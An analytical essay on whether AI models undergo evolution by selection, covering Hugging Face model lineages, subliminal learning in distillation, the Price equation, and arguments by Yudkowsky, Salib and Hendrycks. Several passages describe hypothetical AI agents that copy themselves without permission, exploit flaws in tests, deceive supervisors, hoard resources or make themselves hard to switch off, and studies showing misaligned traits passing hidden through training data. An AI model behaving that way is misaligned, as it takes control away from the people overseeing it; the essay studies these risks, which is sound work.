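Fine-tuned models also resembled their siblings more than their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If each child independently changed a tenth of the traits it inherited, two siblings would differ from each other in nearly a fifth. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same direction, as when two developers each adapt a ten-language model to English.

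The study shows descent with modification on a huge scale, but it is weaker evidence of selection. It measures how child models differ from their parents and does not test whether models with loose licences or English-only support leave more descendants because of those traits. The whole population could drift towards English even if every model had the same number of children, because developers keep making the same change. Laufer and colleagues hypothesise that market pressure explains the trends.

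They did not examine the weights either, so their "DNA" is closer to a description attached to the model. A developer can change a licence without changing the model's behaviour. Fine-tuned models surely inherit behaviour as well, since they start from their parent's weights, but these records cannot show how much. The trees also omit every relationship that a developer failed to record, and some apparent trends may come from changes in the site's forms.

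Downloads are a better guide to which models do well. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 21 percent of Hugging Face downloads go to models made by fine-tuning an earlier model on examples, and 7 percent go to models at least two rounds of modification away from their original ancestor.

### Inheritance through training data

A model can also pass on traits when nobody copies its weights. Developers often train a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an older one, the teacher. They call this distillation and use it mainly to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. The student may start with entirely different weights, but it acquires many of the teacher's abilities. It probably also picks up the teacher's mistakes and turns of phrase, since these appear in the outputs it learns to imitate.

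It is more surprising that a student can acquire a trait that the text never mentions. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the basic experiment as follows:

1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love cats and think about them all the time, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
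2. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, typically 10,000 of them, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student sometimes develops a preference for cats. Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba. Nief and colleagues found it for more animals. In one of their settings, the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. More worrying traits can pass in the same way. According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), Cloud's team showed that a student can pick up misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with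 what its developers intend, from data containing no examples of it.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that makes the effect less mysterious. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that giving the teacher its trait changed those weights by a small amount Δ. On any given input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix recording how the output responds to small changes in each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

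Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which cannot be negative. The student's step therefore never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, whether the inputs concern cats or numbers. The proof covers only one small step from shared starting weights, and does not guarantee that any particular trait will show up in the student's behaviour.

The effect is inconsistent. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's question. The Qwen student that mentioned wolves in half its answers did so in only 12.9 percent when they removed the system prompt used in training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions. They concluded that the effect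 was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

Later evidence counts against part of this conclusion. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small research model. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students developed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the comparison group, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other had a different design, 14 percent did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at language.

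Tang and colleagues then replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn in the same proportions as the teacher's first numbers. In Pythia, these lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect. Much of the signal there apparently came from which numbers the teacher used more often, and a filter for words about animals will miss that.

Evolution depends on whether a trait lasts more than one generation. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then used each as the teacher for a chain of ten students. Every student was a fresh copy of the original Qwen model, trained only on number lists from the model before it. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first students did so in 55.6 percent of answers and the tenth in 21.1 percent, compared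 with none of the 300 answers from the original model. After the first students, each generation kept on average about 90 percent of the previous one's rate.

When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, although measurements of their internal activity still showed a trace of the teacher's training. A developer who tested only the students' answers could have concluded that the trait was gone. But the experiment followed one harmless preference in one kind of model. Vo and colleagues also chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable number lists, so a typical chain might pass the trait on less well.

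This is poor heredity by biological standards, but selection can still work with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two parents, of sizes 0.75 and 1. The smaller has three offspring with an average size of 0.85, and the larger has four with an average of 0.9. The parents differ by 0.25 and their offspring's averages by only 0.05, which gives a heritability of 0.2. If both parents had the same number of offspring, the average size would stay at 0.875. Because the larger parent has more, it rises to (3 × 0.85 + 4 × 0.9)/7, or about 0.879. With perfect inheritance it would rise to about 0.893, an increase five times as large.

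Nobody selected for the owl preference in the ten-generation experiment. If developers had trained several students in each generation and continued with the one that had the strongest preference for owls, the preference would probably have faded more slowly, or not at all. Deleting a model's weights therefore may not end its lineage if its outputs are already in the training data of later models.

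### Humans and AI as one reproducing unit

If scaffolded reproducers can evolve, AI might also evolve as part of something else that reproduces. The precedent is the mitochondrion, the part of our cells that supplies most of their energy. Its ancestors were free-living bacteria that joined another microbe, and the two now reproduce as one. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) describes three routes by which humans and AI might become such a composite.

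In one route, AI systems never reproduce, but developers keep updating them and the systems become so important that they affect which people have children. Rainey accepts that this would change human evolution without creating a new evolving unit, because the combination of human and AI would have no offspring. Another route begins with AI systems that already reproduce and vary independently. These systems and humans would have to become lasting partners, with each side's reproduction depending on the other's.

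The remaining route, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate, needs no self-copying. Suppose institutions gave every child an AI system derived from the ones the child's parents had used, including what those systems had learned. People paired with AI systems would then have children paired with similar ones. Selection could act on these pairs only if the arrangement lasted for generations and the differences between families' systems persisted and affected how many children people had.

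The persistence of family differences seems the least likely of these. People replace their software every few years, and a child born today will probably grow up to use whatever companies are selling in the 2040s. If everyone switched to the same new product, most of the differences between families' systems would be lost. Selection of this kind would also take centuries to have much effect, because human generations are so long.

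Rainey's business example avoids both problems. Companies compete and differ, but they don't usually have offspring. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system, its owners could copy that system into a new office and recruit people to work with it. The new business would resemble the old one, and competition would favour the types that produced the most successful descendants. Franchises already do something like this with manuals. The example only works if the AI system, rather than the local staff or market, accounts for most of the resemblance. If it does, Rainey expects businesses to hire and keep employees who comply with the system, so people could end up essential but subordinate, like mitochondria.

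Rainey calls the whole analysis speculative. Its most useful point for premise 1 is that AI could become part of an evolving lineage while still looking like a tool that people pass on to one another.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2015), answering the same Edge question as Pagel and Raza, went further and described digital information as "the next replicator", after genes and memes. Memes are the ideas, tunes and habits that spread when people imitate one another. She argues that selection among copies is the real designer of our machines, although people imagine that they are. In her view, people keep supplying this new replicator with phones and computers because they want what it gives them in return. She, too, suggests that humans may be becoming like mitochondria.

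Every computer file that anyone has copied is a replicator by Dawkins's broad definition, so Blackmore is right in that sense, but the claim isn't very informative. It supports her conclusion about control only if digital information varies, passes on its variations, and accumulates changes that help it spread even when they make it worse for the people copying it. Software and AI models clearly do the first two, but evidence that they accumulate such changes is harder to find. Blackmore's figures, such as the 100 hours of video that people were uploading to YouTube every minute, show only how much copying there is. Her argument also relies on the theory of memes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that researchers have largely abandoned that theory, although other theories of cultural evolution have absorbed some of its ideas.

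### Who sets the criterion

Viruses and navel oranges both depend on something else to copy them, but they have evolved in very different directions. An infected cell copies whatever suitable genes get in, so the viruses that spread are those best at getting in, including ones that kill the cell. A grower chooses which trees to copy, and the result is a tree whose fruit has no seeds, a trait that would be fatal in the wild. The two cases differ in which traits lead to being copied, and knowing that something else does the copying is not enough to tell which traits those are.

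The same applies to AI. Suppose a company writes a program that tests a hundred model variants every night and copies the highest scorer to its servers. None of the variants reproduces itself, and the company chose the test. But if a variant scores highest by exploiting a flaw in the test, the program will copy it even though nobody decided that it should spread. Conversely, if a system could copy itself but an engineer had to examine and approve each copy first, the engineer would still choose what spreads, much as a breeder chooses which animals reproduce.

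Selection therefore does not require self-reproduction, contrary to Premise 1. Self-copying still matters in practice because when a person has to make each copy, that person can refuse, whatever the criterion for copying has been until then. An agent that copied itself without permission would take away the chance to refuse, and its success would depend on how well it found computers to run on and avoided removal.

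## Copying errors and other sources of heritable variation

Premise 1 also specifies "heritable error", which implies that evolution depends on copying mistakes, but Lewontin required only that individuals differ and that offspring inherit the differences. How much mistakes matter depends on what selection can do with existing differences and on what happens when new ones arise. George Price's equation, published in the early 1970s, separates these two effects.

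### The Price equation

Suppose every member of a population has some measurable trait z, such as the length of a finch's beak or the share of a chatbot's answers that flatter the user. From one generation to the next,

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × d).

The terms have these meanings:

- **w** is relative fitness, the number of copies a member leaves divided by the average for the population.
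- **Cov(w, z)**, the selection term, is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if members with a high z leave more copies than others. It is zero if all members leave the same number of copies or all have the same z.
- **d** is the difference between the average z of a member's offspring and the member's own z.
- **E(w × d)**, the transmission term, is the average of w × d over the population, so members with many offspring count for more. It is zero if every copy is exact.

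*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* derives the equation by splitting each generation into two steps. Selection changes the proportions of the existing types, and then copying changes the traits of each type's offspring. The derivation makes no assumption about who does the copying or why offspring differ from their parents.

### What exact copying allows

In a hypothetical population of programs, 99 percent leave one copy each per round and 1 percent leave two. The copies are exact and replace the programs they came from. If z is 1 for a fast copier and 0 for a slow one, the average of z is x, the fast copiers' share of the population. The average number of copies per program is 1 + x, the transmission term is zero, and the selection term is x(1 − x)/(1 + x).

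At the start this is 0.01 × 0.99/1.01, or about 0.0098, so the share nearly doubles in the first round.

| Round | Share of fast copiers | Gain in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0 points |
| 3 | 7.5% | 6.4 points |
| 6 | 39.3% | 17.1 points |
| 7 | 56.4% | 15.7 points |
| 10 | 91.2% | 4.2 points |
| 14 | 99.4% | 0.3 points |

The fast copiers pass half the population in the seventh round and make up nearly all of it by the fourteenth. Once x reaches 1, the factor 1 − x is zero, and the change stops because only fast copiers remain.

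The same thing happens with any number of variants. If z is fitness, the selection term is the variance of fitness divided by its average, which is never negative. With exact copying, average fitness therefore rises to that of the best type present at the start and then stops. A population of 10,000 different programs would end up consisting only of copies of the best one.

Exact copying therefore allows sorting but not continued adaptation, though sorting can still be dangerous. If the rare variant in the example copied itself quickly because it ignored requests to stop, it would become the majority after seven rounds of error-free copying.

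### When errors outrun selection

If one in ten of the fast copiers' copies comes out slow, and slow copiers never produce fast ones, a fast copier leaves 1.8 fast copies per round and the fast share levels off at 80 percent. At that point selection adds 8.9 percentage points each round and copying errors remove the same amount. If half of the fast copiers' copies come out slow, a fast copier leaves only one fast copy per round, just as a slow copier leaves one slow copy. The slow type also gains all the faulty copies, so the fast share falls towards zero even though fast copiers still make twice as many copies.

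The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out a general version of this in 1971. Take a sequence of L letters and let u be the chance of getting any one letter wrong. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. If the best sequence multiplies σ times as fast as its mutants, it can keep its place only while

σ(1 − u)^L > 1, or roughly L < (ln σ)/u.

The error threshold is the error rate beyond which copying loses gains faster than selection can keep them. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* gives a standard illustration. With an error rate of 1 percent, selection can maintain a sequence of no more than about 100 letters, enough to specify a protein of only 33 amino acids. This limit was a serious puzzle for theories of the origin of life, because the first self-copying molecules probably copied themselves inaccurately.

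Most present-day organisms stay well within the limit of about one error per copied genome. *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* reports that microbes with DNA genomes make only 0.003 to 0.004 errors per copy. Many RNA viruses make about one, according to Wilke's *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (2005).

Wilke warns against treating the error threshold as a universal law. Eigen's simple formula assumes that one sequence has high fitness and all the others share the same lower fitness, with none of them lethal. Wilke cites a proof that no threshold exists if some mutants are lethal, but *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* concludes the opposite.

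High error rates can also cause a type that multiplies quickly but is easily broken by mutation to lose to a slower one whose mutants still work. Biologists call this survival of the flattest. Wilke describes how Comas and colleagues demonstrated it with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Even in populations of 250, the slower but sturdier strain won consistently once the mutation rate was high enough.

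### DNA and digital files

Biologists measure the rate of copying errors either per replication, meaning each time a cell copies its DNA to divide, or per generation, meaning from parent to child. In animals, a generation includes many cell divisions.

The enzymes that copy human DNA get about one letter in 100,000 wrong. That would mean some 60,000 errors each time a cell divides, but proofreading and repair reduce the rate to between one in a billion and one in ten billion, according to *Links between DNA Replication, Stem Cells and Cancer* and *Risks at the DNA Replication Fork*. Errors from many replications add up between parent and child. *The impact of paternal age on new mutations and disease* puts the human rate at 1.2 × 10^−8 per letter per generation, or about 60 new single-letter mutations in each child. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* finds similar rates in other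 animals, nearly all between 10^−9 and 10^−8 per letter per generation, although their generation times differ a thousandfold.

A bacterial generation is one cell division. *Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* estimates a rate of 8.9 × 10^−11 mutations per base pair per generation in *E. coli* that had bred in a laboratory for 40,000 generations.

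Boudry and Friederich also compare DNA with digital files, but they cite 10^−10 as the rate per generation. That is about right for one replication, but the human rate per generation is roughly a hundred times higher.

Digital copying also introduces errors. StorageMojo's *CERN's data corruption research* (2007) describes a test that year in which more than 3,000 machines at the physics laboratory CERN each wrote a two-gigabyte file every two hours and read it back. Over five weeks, the test found 500 errors on 100 machines. If every machine kept to the schedule, they wrote about 2.5 million gigabytes, with about one error per 5,000 gigabytes.

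| Material | Counted per | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human DNA before proofreading and repair | Replication | 1 in 100,000 letters |
| Human DNA after proofreading and repair | Replication | 1 in 1 to 10 billion letters |
| Human DNA | Generation | 1 in 83 million letters |
| *E. coli* DNA | Generation (one division) | 1 in 11 billion letters |
| Files in CERN's test | One writing and reading | 1 error in 40 trillion bits |

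At CERN's error rate, about one in 35 copies of a 144-gigabyte model would contain an error. Four-fifths of the errors came from a single fault in the disks' built-in software, which CERN then fixed. Excluding those errors, about one copy in 175 would contain an error. Some errors damaged thousands of bytes at once, so they are only roughly comparable to changes in single letters of DNA.

These rates apply before anyone checks the copy. In *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues studied silent corruption, which is damage that a disk does not report, in systems containing 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months. The usual protection is a checksum, a short number that a program computes from the whole file. If the copy's checksum differs from the original's, the program discards the copy and tries again. With a 256-bit checksum, a randomly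 damaged copy has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of matching the original's checksum. Comparing the two files bit by bit removes that chance, as long as the comparison works.

A cell's repair enzymes compare the new strand of DNA with the old one in a similar way, but they miss some mistakes, and the cell divides anyway. Software can be set not to run a copy until it matches the original exactly. If AI systems could vary only through copying errors, they would soon be in the same position as the fast and slow copiers after the fourteenth round.

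### Why corporations and nanodevices might not evolve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, used reasoning of this kind in two essays in November 2007. He was replying to the claim that selection will continue forever wherever competitors share limited resources and pass on their traits, and he asked how much selection there would be.

The calculation in Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) starts with a mutation whose carriers have 3 percent more offspring than other individuals. The average time for such a mutation to spread through a whole population is

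2 ln(N)/s generations,

where N is the size of the population and s is the advantage, here 0.03. A simplified derivation uses the ratio of carriers to non-carriers. This ratio starts near 1/N, with one carrier, and ends near N, with one non-carrier left, so it has to grow by a factor of N². It grows by a factor of about e^s per generation, and e^(st) = N² gives t = 2 ln(N)/s. For a population of 100,000 that is 2 × 11.51/0.03, or about 768 generations.

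A new mutation with a 3 percent advantage (s = 0.03) has only about a 2s, or 6 percent, chance of spreading, because its first few carriers may die without offspring by bad luck. In a population of a million with 10^−8 errors per letter per generation, a particular mutation arises only about once in a hundred generations. The first one that spreads would therefore appear after about 1,700 generations, on average.

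Complex organs take even longer to evolve because their parts depend on one another. Suppose gene B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to individuals that also have gene A. When 1 percent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 percent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 percent. In practice, B spreads only after A is common. Yudkowsky points out that a human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

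Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) applies this to corporations, which people expected to evolve. Corporations compete, fail and occasionally spin off new ones, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely because much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who cannot be in two companies at once. If a great-great-grandchild barely resembles its ancestor, selection can accumulate over about four generations at most. Bankruptcy only removes bad designs from among those that people thought up. Rainey's imagined business, which stores its routines in an AI system and copies that system into each new office, would avoid much of this copying problem.

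Nanodevices, microscopic machines that build copies of themselves, have the opposite problem, because their copying could be so accurate that they hardly vary. Yudkowsky imagines a heritable assembly fault that shortens the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. The trait correlates perfectly with faster reproduction, but the covariance in the Price equation is tiny because reproduction rates barely differ. With an advantage of about 10^−8, the formula above gives more than two billion generations for the trait to spread through a population of 100,000. The devices would run out of material long before that. A hundred doublings turn one device into 10^30, and after that new ones can appear only as fast as old ones disappear.

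### The same conditions for AI models

Yudkowsky ends with a list of conditions that together produce enough cumulative selection for complex adaptations. Today's AI models meet most of them, at least in part.

| Condition | Today's AI models |
|---|---|
| The entities replicate | Yes, because people copy them |
| They differ substantially in their traits | Yes, in abilities, languages, manner and licences |
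| They differ substantially in how much they reproduce | Yes. Only two of the IBM model's 18 children on Hugging Face had children of their own |
| The same traits keep leading to more copies | Partly. Users go on wanting capable models, but other preferences change quickly |
| Descendants inherit traits accurately over many generations | Partly. Exact copies do, but a round of fine-tuning can erase what earlier rounds added |
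| New members often replace a large part of the population | Yes. Developers keep bringing out new models and withdrawing old ones |
| All of this continues for many generations | Not so far. The longest lineages on Hugging Face have nearly 40 generations |

The last condition may be less of a weak point than the gap between 40 and 768 suggests, because the figure of 768 is for an advantage of only 3 percent. A variant that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals needs only about 33 generations to go from one member of a population of 100,000 to nearly all of it. AI models often differ in popularity by much more than a factor of two.

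The comparison with corporations is more reassuring. A company that picks the best of 100 variants supplies log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of information, so ten rounds supply about 66 bits. That is enough to determine whether a model flatters people or contradicts them, provided the variants include both kinds, but far too little to specify the machinery that lets a model write a sentence, which comes from training. On Yudkowsky's reasoning, selection among AI models chooses between complicated models that some other process has built.

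The listed conditions are sufficient together, but Yudkowsky does not show that each is necessary. A reader commenting on the essay points out that selection can do harm without building anything complex. If nanodevices copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them, one mutation that breaks the circuit would let the mutant's descendants multiply without limit after a single step of selection. An AI system trained to ask permission before copying itself could fail in the same way, without 768 generations of selection.

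### Where differences between AI models come from

Boudry and Friederich ask whether variation in AI will come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers. They leave the question open for future systems. For present systems, the way people make new models from old ones largely answers it.

Fine-tuning can shift all of a model's weights in a coordinated way, and every later copy of the fine-tuned model has the new values. A flipped bit changes only one weight out of billions. Many derived models on Hugging Face have a different task from their parent, a change that random damage to a file would hardly ever produce.

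**Merging** combines the weights of two or more parent models, most simply by averaging them: w = a × w₁ + (1 − a) × w₂, where a sets each parent's share. It works best when both parents are fine-tuned versions of the same ancestor, because their weights still correspond. The child may inherit abilities from both parents, as in sexual reproduction.

**Redesign** means changing the network's structure, the training data or the training method, then training a new model from scratch. The new model inherits no weights. Its similarities to its predecessors come from the code, data and know-how that the developers kept.

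**Stored memory** is a source of heritable variation in AI agents. An agent can rewrite its notes, and its copies start from the latest version, so something it learns can be part of every later copy. Animals cannot pass on acquired traits this way through their genes, so a blacksmith's children are not born with strong arms.

Quantization comes closest to a copying error, because rounding changes nearly all the weights and nobody chooses the individual changes, although someone does choose to round. None of the IBM model's quantized children had children of their own, so that lineage continued through fine-tuning. Even computer viruses that change from copy to copy usually do so because somebody programmed them to.

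Premise 1 is too narrow if "heritable error" means a mistake in copying, because AI models would still vary and pass on their variations even if every file transfer were perfect. Boudry and Friederich themselves accept that selection still occurs when a guided search supplies the variation.

A broader reading of "error" that includes unintended effects of training is more plausible. A developer who fine-tunes a model to write better legal letters might also make it more inclined to flatter lawyers, without noticing. Similarly, the student models picked up a preference for owls from lists of numbers. In both cases, the copying is accurate and the training is deliberate, but later models can inherit a trait that the developer didn't intend. Checksums can't detect these changes because they show only that a file matches the one its developer meant to copy.

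### Directed changes and large steps

Most random mutations that affect fitness reduce it, so the transmission term of the Price equation for fitness is usually negative, and selection has to make up the loss. When designers make the changes, the term can be positive, so a population can improve, or acquire any other trait its designers favour, without selection. The shift towards English-only models on Hugging Face could be an example, if it came entirely from the transmission term.

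Random changes also have to be small. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* includes a model of biological evolution that shows why. Fitness is highest at one point and falls off in every direction like a bell curve of width s. Each offspring differs from its parent by a random amount of typical size m in each of n traits. With v = m²/s², the population's long-run average fitness, as a fraction of the maximum, is

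(2/(2 + v + √(v² + 4v)))^(n/2).

When an organism depends on many traits at once, a large random mutation almost always spoils some of them. With 100 traits and mutations a tenth as wide as the fitness peak, average fitness settles at 0.7 percent of the maximum. If the mutations are ten times smaller, it settles at 61 percent.

A designer can make a large change and adjust everything else to match. A change that would take blind selection thousands of generations may take a developer a week, which undermines any reassurance based on the slowness of evolution. Harris expects AI systems that design their own successors to produce some that have little in common with their parents.

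The less a successor has in common with its parent, the less it inherits of whatever made the parent successful. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when designers replace whole systems at once or copy improvements from one lineage to another. Their point about replacement seems right, because selection cannot build on a slight tendency towards selfishness if nothing carries over from one model to the next.

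Copying between lineages is less reassuring. Bacteria exchange genes across species, which has helped antibiotic resistance spread faster than it could have by descent alone. In AI, the equivalent of the gene could be a training method, a dataset or a page of instructions for agents, and a harmful one could spread through many otherwise unrelated systems. Mixing lineages makes a family tree harder to trace, but it does not stop selection among the methods, datasets and instructions that people share.

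### Would AI systems keep their copies identical?

An AI system that had goals and could copy itself would have a reason to prevent variation, because a copy with different goals might work against it. Exact copying takes little compute, so a capable system could check every copy and destroy the faulty ones. Selection could still favor some of these systems over others, but there would be no new variation in their weights.

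Some people argue that no machine could keep correcting its errors forever if it had to maintain itself without human help. Comparing a file with a reference copy will catch a flipped bit, they say, but a system that keeps learning changes its own code on purpose, so no reference copy exists to show which changes are errors. Its hardware would also wear out, and the replacement parts it manufactured would never be physically identical. Some variants would happen to make the system produce more parts like themselves. On this view, the system would eventually come to promote its own spread at the expense of conditions that humans need to live.

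Sceptics reply that redundancy can make errors as rare as anyone likes. Suppose a system stores its goals in three places, regularly compares the copies bit by bit and goes with the majority. If the chance that a given bit flips in one copy between checks is one in a million, the chance that two of the three copies are wrong about the same bit is about 3 in a trillion. With nine copies, which take only three times as much storage, five would have to be wrong, and the chance falls to about 10^−28. Sceptics also object that even if some variation is inevitable, the argument does not establish how fast it accumulates. It includes no calculation of mutation rates or selective advantages, and a tiny advantage can take longer to matter than anyone needs to plan for, as Yudkowsky's nanodevices illustrate.

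These replies work well for stored data and less well for learning. There is no known equivalent of a checksum for verifying that a system's goals are the same after a year of new experience. The system could freeze its weights and learn only by taking notes, but the notes would also affect its behaviour. It could wipe them regularly, but it would then forget what it had learned. A system that has to adapt to a changing world probably can't eliminate heritable variation, but it might keep the variation small and test for unwanted changes.

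### Whether AI systems would build better successors

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that capable AI systems would hesitate to make the largest kind of change, creating a more capable successor. In his view, they would have the same reasons to worry about a successor as humans have to worry about AI, because it might have different goals and would be better at pursuing them. Salib uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would behave, and his argument does not depend on machines having feelings.

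Giving the successor the same training would not solve the problem. In an experiment Salib describes, researchers trained an AI system to open locked chests and rewarded it only for opening them. Each chest needed a key, and during training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the system still collected every key, although half were useless. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under the training conditions.

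Salib applies this to an imaginary system that came to value bending metal when people trained it to make paper clips. The system trains a successor on the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. The successor is better by the standard of the reward, but it competes with the original system for metal.

Salib thinks even exact copies could be rivals. Training usually rewards a system for what it does itself, so its goal may refer to itself, as in "maximize the metal that I bend". A copy with that goal would want to bend the metal itself. If this is right, an AI system might avoid unchecked copying as well as redesign. But a system rewarded for finishing a task might equally learn to care that the task gets done, no matter who does it, and copies with that goal could cooperate.

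Much depends on the order in which AI systems become able to recognise this danger, improve themselves, and ensure that a successor shares their goals. Salib expects recognition to come first, because nearly all humans can grasp the danger, few can improve AI, and none has found a reliable way to give a more capable system the right goals. AI systems of roughly human ability would then want to solve that last problem before improving themselves further. Salib predicts that AI capability will plateau at about this level if the systems can influence the decision. They might also enforce the pause on one another, since they could inspect each other's code and there would be few of them at first.

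The online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues instead that systems that can improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal (*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*). Some improvements, such as faster chips or better software tools, also carry little of the risk that worries Salib, because they need not change a system's goals. Salib accepts that new hardware is safer than retraining, but thinks a very large increase in speed could still alter what a system values.

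Evolution depends more on the differences between systems than on how the typical system behaves. Suppose 99 in 100 systems refuse to build successors, and the remaining one, which doesn't care whether its goals survive, builds successors that spread twice as fast. If the successors inherit both traits, their number relative to the other systems doubles each round, and they are the majority after seven rounds. Such caution would hold back evolution only if almost every system had it, or if the cautious systems could stop the others.

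Salib's argument also assumes that AI systems can choose whether to improve AI, and they may not have that choice. A contributor to the online discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* objects that once AI systems are able to improve AI, their makers will have them do it, and that this has in some ways already begun. If a system declined, its developer could give the work to a more willing one.

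## Selection controlled by humans and selection that nobody controls

Selection can act on AI systems even when people do all the copying, and it can act on variation from any source, but these facts don't determine which traits it will favour. Selection shaped both dairy cows and lions. A dairy cow gives far more milk than her calf can drink and lets people take it. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs already there, which makes their mothers ready to mate sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread.

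Killing cubs is selfish in the biologist's sense, because it helps the killer leave more descendants at the expense of others. A trait can be selfish in this sense without any intention. The dispute about AI is largely over whether humans will control its selection, as they do with cows, or nobody will, as with lions.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it will resemble the lion's. The argument has three steps:

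1. **Lewontin's conditions already hold for AI.** Many AI systems exist and they differ from one another. People keep and copy some more than others, and later systems retain features of the ones that did well.
2. **Competition strengthens selection.** A company that lets AI make more of its decisions can move faster and more cheaply than one whose staff check everything, so its rivals must follow or lose business. Armies face similar pressure. As people supervise less, their intentions have less effect on which systems spread. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and generations become very short.
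3. **Selection favours selfishness.** An agent with orders never to break the law has fewer options than one with orders not to get caught. The second will sometimes get better results, so people will copy it more. Agents that deceive their supervisors, gather resources or make themselves hard to switch off have similar advantages.

As Boudry and Friederich summarise this part of the argument, altruism can also evolve, but only when it benefits relatives or when the helper gets something back, directly or indirectly. Hendrycks thinks AI systems that surpass humans in every respect are unlikely to meet these conditions, because humans would not be their relatives and might have little to offer them in return.

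Most of the disagreement is about step 2. Step 1 is true of domesticated cows as well as wild lions. Step 3 describes what happens when an agent's success depends only on its results. The people copying the agents can make success depend on other things, unless competition prevents this.

Owners can slow or reverse the spread of agents that cut corners by removing them, even if competition favors those agents as strongly as before. Suppose corner-cutting agents earn more for their owners, and their numbers therefore grow by 10 percent per round relative to honest agents. If they begin as one agent in a thousand, they are the majority after 73 rounds. Now suppose owners catch and withdraw 5 percent of the corner-cutters in each round. The relative growth factor falls to 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, and they need 157 rounds to become the majority. If owners catch 10 percent, the factor is 0.99 and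 the corner-cutters slowly disappear.

### How Darwinian AI evolution is

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they regard those conditions as a bare minimum. They borrow a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension measures how closely a population resembles a textbook case of natural selection in one respect. Populations close to the textbook case are paradigmatic, and the rest are marginal to some degree.

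Their marginal cases include empires, which grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce, and slime moulds, which have no clear division between reproductive cells and others. The cells of a growing body are also marginal because, although they multiply, their differences in survival do not depend on fitness.

The table gives the main dimensions that Boudry and Friederich discuss, and where today's AI models seem to fall on each.

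| Dimension | Paradigmatic case | Today's AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional mutations | Exact for files, much looser for retrained models |
| Specialised reproduction | Only some cells, such as eggs, found the next generation | Weights get passed on, while most running instances leave nothing behind |
| Fitness landscape | Smooth, so similar variants have similar fitness | Matters less, because designers can jump between distant designs |
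| Cause of success | The individual's own traits | Partly the model's abilities, partly its price and its maker's reputation |
| Route of inheritance | From a small number of parents | Also from rivals, through shared methods and data |
| Direction of change | Blind to what would be useful | Mostly aimed at improvement |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last dimension the most important. Engineers understand their systems imperfectly but can predict what many changes will do. Boudry and Friederich think the process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planning directs more of it. They apply this to self-improving AI systems as well as to human engineers.

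The framework weakens Hendrycks's argument. Selfishness is common in nature, where evolution is mostly paradigmatic, and there is less reason to expect it from a process so unlike natural evolution. But a population's position in Darwinian space does not determine which traits will spread. Plant breeders choose the parents and plan the crosses, which puts maize far from the paradigm, yet they have changed it enormously. A company that sets out to make an engaging chatbot might, in a single release and with hardly any natural selection, produce one that people struggle to stop using. The framework is reassuring only when combined with a second argument about what the people directing the process want.

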